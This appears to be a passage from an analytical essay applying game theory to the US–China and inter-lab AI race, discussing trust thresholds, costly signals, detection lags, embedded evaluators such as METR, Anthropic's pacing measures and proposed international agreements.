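The relevant q is the decision-makers' own estimate. Ikaxas notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said it is probably not negligible. Ikaxas infers from this that, on the lab leaders' own views, cooperation with China should be possible.

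These leaders' probability estimates, however, reveal little about whether they have reason to race unless we also know how bad they think a catastrophe would be. If D is 9W, a leader who puts the risk at exactly 10 percent has a trust threshold of 100 percent, so any doubt about the rival is a reason to race. At the same estimate, a leader who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good needs only 9 percent confidence in the rival. Political leaders, who would have to make any agreement between countries, have said much less about both the probability of a catastrophe and how bad it would be.

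### Whether the prize is too big

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable. He wrote that a country a few months behind could be left behind for good, so the incentive to break out of an agreement is too great, and so is the fear that others will. The incentive raises T, the payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates, and can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear only lowers S, the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects, which can't turn one into the other on its own.

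Ikaxas notes that the loser's payoff doesn't affect the value of q at which the game changes, but it does affect how confident each side must be that the other will hold back before it is worth holding back too. With D = 9W and q at 15 percent, each side must be at least 63 percent confident if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 77 percent if losing is three times as bad. So Aschenbrenner's fear could wreck an agreement even where the game is a stag hunt.

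Others think that a large prize makes racing more dangerous for the racer as well. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start by assuming that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, which might lead the United States to race. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish developer.

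Still, W may be larger for some people than Ikaxas allows. A commenter on the post said that fast progress could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Ikaxas answered that government decision-makers mostly don't think this way, but that lab chiefs might well. For a leader who values winning as much as avoiding catastrophe, the game is a stag hunt only if q is above 50 percent.

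Rivals in an AI race can also sabotage each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth but both sides end up choosing sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes each made the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added cumulative shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment. This fits the pattern in the other models. The sabotage result deserves less weight if sabotage wouldn't work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects aren't credible.

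### Whether both sides judge the risk alike

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the risks and rewards the same way. Suppose the United States puts the shared cost at 3 and China puts it at 1. China then has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates whatever the United States does. The United States expects this, so it accelerates too and gets 3 instead of the 6 it would have gotten from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is ruled out even if only one side has these payoffs. Even if China privately agrees that the cost is 3, the United States has to be at least 67 percent sure that China puts the cost at 3 and trusts the United States in return before it makes sense to hold back.

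The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that China wouldn't obey limits on AI (NIPP, 2026). It compares such limits with the Versailles Treaty and Soviet arms control. It also argues that because China is behind in foundation models and advanced hardware, China gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up.

Being behind doesn't have this effect in Ikaxas's model. With D = 9W and q = 15 percent again, a country with a one-in-four chance of winning if both build needs to be only 46 percent sure of its rival's restraint, while the favourite needs to be 72 percent sure. The weaker country has less to lose by staying out of an all-out race because it would probably lose one. (In the 2013 race model the laggard is the one that is tempted, but in that model the leader still builds its AI under mutual restraint.) NIPP's conclusion therefore needs a further claim,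 such as that Chinese leaders think the danger is smaller or the prize larger than American leaders do. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from China's being behind.

### What leaders' statements can show

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right. Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that." *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* (Transformer, 2026) reports that Hassabis went further in another session, when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. In a World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei also warns that something could go wrong if everyone races too fast for guardrails.

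If the two men meant what they said, they prefer going slowly together to racing together, so R is greater than P for them. This rules out deadlock but doesn't show whether R is also greater than T. The question about a universal pause doesn't show this either, because it omits the case in which only one's own company continues.

Such statements are also easy to make. In a prisoner's dilemma, the head of a company wants everyone else to slow down, and so has good reason to recommend it. A leading company may favour a slowdown that preserves its lead, and Fudenberg and Koh note critics' concern that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents.

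The employees' statement of July 2026 has similar limits. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026), after talking to signatories, that many of them don't want a pause. People in a stag hunt would want the tools it calls for so that they could trust each other, but people in a prisoner's dilemma might also want them so that somebody could enforce a deal. It would be more revealing to ask a lab leader whether he would carry on if he knew that all his rivals had already stopped.

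## What the stag hunt implies for trust, verification and agreements

Developers in a stag hunt mainly need confidence in each other rather than penalties. Promising restraint would be the simplest way to build that confidence, but the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise may carry no information.

### Why a promise may tell a rival nothing

In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, a developer that plans to hold back gets 4 if its rival does the same and 0 if the rival races, so it has good reason to promise restraint and ask for restraint in return. But a developer that plans to race also wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. Both kinds of developer will make the same promise, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind it faces.

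Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this argument in experiments and noted that the economists Farrell and Rabin suspected talk would work anyway. Their view has some merit, because if the rival believes the promise, the developer gets 4 by keeping it and only 3 by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where T is 5, the developer would do best by breaking it.

Aumann's objection also depends on T being greater than P. A hare is worth 3 to Skyrms's hunters whatever the others do, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. But in the models of Abraham and colleagues, Ikaxas, and Fudenberg and Koh, a racer always does better if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to lie.

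Anthropic met this kind of doubt when it floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. It said that a pause would need participation from the leading labs and a credible way for them to show that they had slowed. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

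### Signals that cost something

A developer can show more convincingly that it intends to cooperate by doing something a dishonest rival would not copy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Here is a simple example. Two developers split their contest into a first step with 60 percent of the payoffs and a second step with the other 40 percent. Each thinks the other is equally likely to be trustworthy, with the stag hunt payoffs, or untrustworthy, with T at 5. Trustworthy developers hold back in the first step, and hold back in the second if the other did so in the first. Untrustworthy developers race throughout. One developer's average payoffs are then:

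| | Holds back in the first step | Races in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy developer** | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| **Untrustworthy developer** | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Each developer does better by behaving according to its type, so the first step reveals which developers can be trusted. Two trustworthy developers then cooperate throughout. With 50 percent trust and no first step, they would both have raced.

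In this example, holding back at first signals trustworthiness only if the first step carries between one half and two thirds of the payoffs. If it carried only 10 percent, an untrustworthy developer would get 3.35 by holding back at first and cheating later, against 2.15 by racing from the start. It would therefore copy the signal, making it worthless. If the first step carried more than two thirds, a trustworthy developer would not risk holding back.

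### Detection, and a rival that may never stop

Verification could replace some of this trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. The danger lasts as long as either firm is still advancing. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay, which averages 1 divided by the detection rate.

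In their main example, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. One unit of time is therefore the average wait for a disaster during a race. Per unit of current profit, a firm's payoffs are:

- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does

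Suppose first that each firm knows the other is rational. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop, because each knows that the other will follow. With a delay, a firm that stops first loses ground and stays exposed to disaster until its rival notices. When the detection rate is below 1/15, meaning an average delay of more than 15 units, stopping first is worse than racing forever. Racing can then be an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one. Above 1/15, firms stop eventually in every equilibrium. When the danger is greater, slower detection is enough to make firms stop. Doubling the hazard, for example, would lower the cutoff to 1/35.

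Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival will never stop. They call such a rival "crazy", but a sane one that thought the danger was small would behave the same way. Trust is now the chance that the rival is rational. With a detection rate of 0.5, their formulas give three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen between rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They always race forever |
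| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may stop at once or race forever |
| Above 17.4% | They may stop at once, and the chance that they race forever has a ceiling, which is about 4% when trust is 50% |

Faster detection does not always help. Firms can stop in two ways, and detection affects them differently.

The firms can stop together at an agreed time, but each is tempted to keep going until it learns that its rival has stopped. Waiting protects a firm against a rival that never stops, since it gets a payoff of 1.18 instead of 0.74. If the rival has stopped, waiting needlessly prolongs the danger. Faster detection shortens this dangerous period, which makes waiting more attractive and stopping together harder.

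Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows. Faster detection makes this easier.

Suppose the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8 percent. Up to a detection rate of about 0.43, the loss from waiting is large enough that rational firms can stop together. Between 0.43 and 1.79, waiting is too attractive for them to stop together, but detection is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Above 1.79, where the average detection delay is less than 0.56 time units, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

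In the example, this result holds only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together breaks down. Below about 5 percent, even instant detection can't prevent a race. These levels are low because racing is so dangerous in the example, and a less dangerous technology would require more trust.

The model also assumes that stopping removes the danger. If AI systems already built remained dangerous after firms stopped, a severe but constant risk would not end the race, because stopping would not reduce it. Higher background risk could even prolong the race by leaving firms with less to lose.

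### How long a breach can stay hidden

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model what happens when a firm can speed up in secret. Each firm can hide its newest model for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm that speeds up during this detection lag keeps its lead even after its rival starts racing in response.

The detection lag matters only when the hazard is moderate. If the hazard is low, firms would rather race than both hold back, so even immediate detection would not help. If it is high enough, racing is a mistake even if the rival never finds out. In between, pacing is possible only if the lag does not exceed some maximum.

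In the earlier example from that paper, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3 give these limits:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09, or 5% of the average wait for a disaster |
| 0.9 | 0.61, or 55% of the average wait |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so the firms will pace only if they expect restraint from each other.

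Shorter lags never hurt here, whereas faster detection sometimes does in *Racing to Ruin*, partly because firms detect different things in the two models. Quick news of a breach discourages cheating, but learning quickly that a rival has stopped can tempt a firm to wait for the rival to stop first. An agreement would probably work better if its monitors reported breaches and it set a fixed date for everyone to slow down.

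### More than two players

A lab with several rivals may not have enough reason to hold back even if it is 90 percent confident that each of them will. If it has four rivals and treats their choices as independent, the probability that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 65.6 percent, just short of the two-thirds threshold.

Assuming that labs decide independently may be too pessimistic. Labs that answer to the same regulator might all hold back or all race, and the chance that all four hold back could then be close to 90 percent. Watching each other also helps. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for perfect observation extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see it stop and face the same choice.

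*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) simulated 100 researchers who form random groups and either make some sacrifice to follow an ethical norm or ignore it. If too few members of a group follow the norm, everyone in it risks a loss. Researchers tend to copy those who are doing better. Cooperation spread most easily when groups were small, the sacrifice was small, the perceived risk of loss was high and a small share of cooperators was enough to avoid it.

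Group size matters because one person's choice is less likely to be decisive in a big group. Suppose at least half of a group must cooperate to avoid failure, each of the others cooperates with probability one half, and failure brings an expected loss of 0.5. In a group of two, one member's choice is decisive half the time, so cooperating is worth up to 0.25. In a group of 20, it is decisive about 18 percent of the time, so cooperating is worth up to 0.09. A norm that requires each member to give up 0.1 would therefore appeal to members of the small group but not the large one.

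LaCroix and Mohseni recommend small voluntary groups and modest proposals, and warn that bundling many demands may cause all of them to fail. This is sensible advice for ethics codes, but it applies less well to the most dangerous AI. In their model a failure hurts only the group that failed, but a group of careful labs would not be safe from a disaster at a lab outside it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

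In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation and some voluntary measures. One measure was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls this delay very substantial because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

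The effect on dangerous capabilities looks much smaller, because research continues while pretraining is delayed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's median estimate of a two- or three-day setback to these capabilities, but thought it slightly too low.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and Amodei suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Two estimates of the effects, both from the AI Futures Project's modelling, are:

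| Waiting period | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for 60 days |

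These estimates assume that the waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid progress. None of the measures comes close to gaining a year. Gould and Bostock explain that the gains are limited because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

As a signal, the six-week delay resembles the 10 percent first step. A company that meant to race later might well copy it, since it would lose a little commercially and very little in capability. Moving researchers from capabilities work to safety work, which a commenter on StanislavKrym's post lists among Anthropic's other measures, would probably be more convincing because it is harder to reverse.

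A company can take small steps alone without giving up much, but a rival needs to know what the company will do when restraint would mean a large sacrifice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint about earlier slowdowns when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than one-off decisions.

### Evaluators inside the labs

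Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace AI development. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

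Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators like METR could shorten or eliminate the detection lag. But the lag that matters ends only when a rival finds out, so any delay in publishing an evaluator's findings adds to it. An evaluator might notice within days that Anthropic had broken a commitment, but this would reassure OpenAI only if OpenAI expected to hear about it soon.

Redactions can matter even more. When METR reported in November on how quickly Anthropic's AI research was accelerating, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable, and in the 2013 race model, teams can also take more risks when they know a rival is close. Evaluators could avoid these problems by promptly telling rivals only whether a company was keeping its commitments.

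### Agreements between countries

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called in November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Aumann's objection applies to the general principle, because a government that planned to race would also want others to sign it. The independent checks could provide more assurance, depending on who carries them out and how much access the inspectors get.

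The waiting period shows how hard such checks could be, even when the rule is clear. For 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An evaluator inside the company could probably discover within days which model its researchers were using, but would miss a secret project at another site. A foreign government watching from outside would have far more trouble, because the same data centre can serve customers one day and run AI research the next.

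Amodei says that verifying compliance by authoritarian governments is a serious challenge. The United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, but each side would learn only what the other chose to report.

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause would be a stronger signal than a six-week delay because the United States would sacrifice much more, and being able to resume limits the harm if it misjudges China. But Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States could not wait long for an answer. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.
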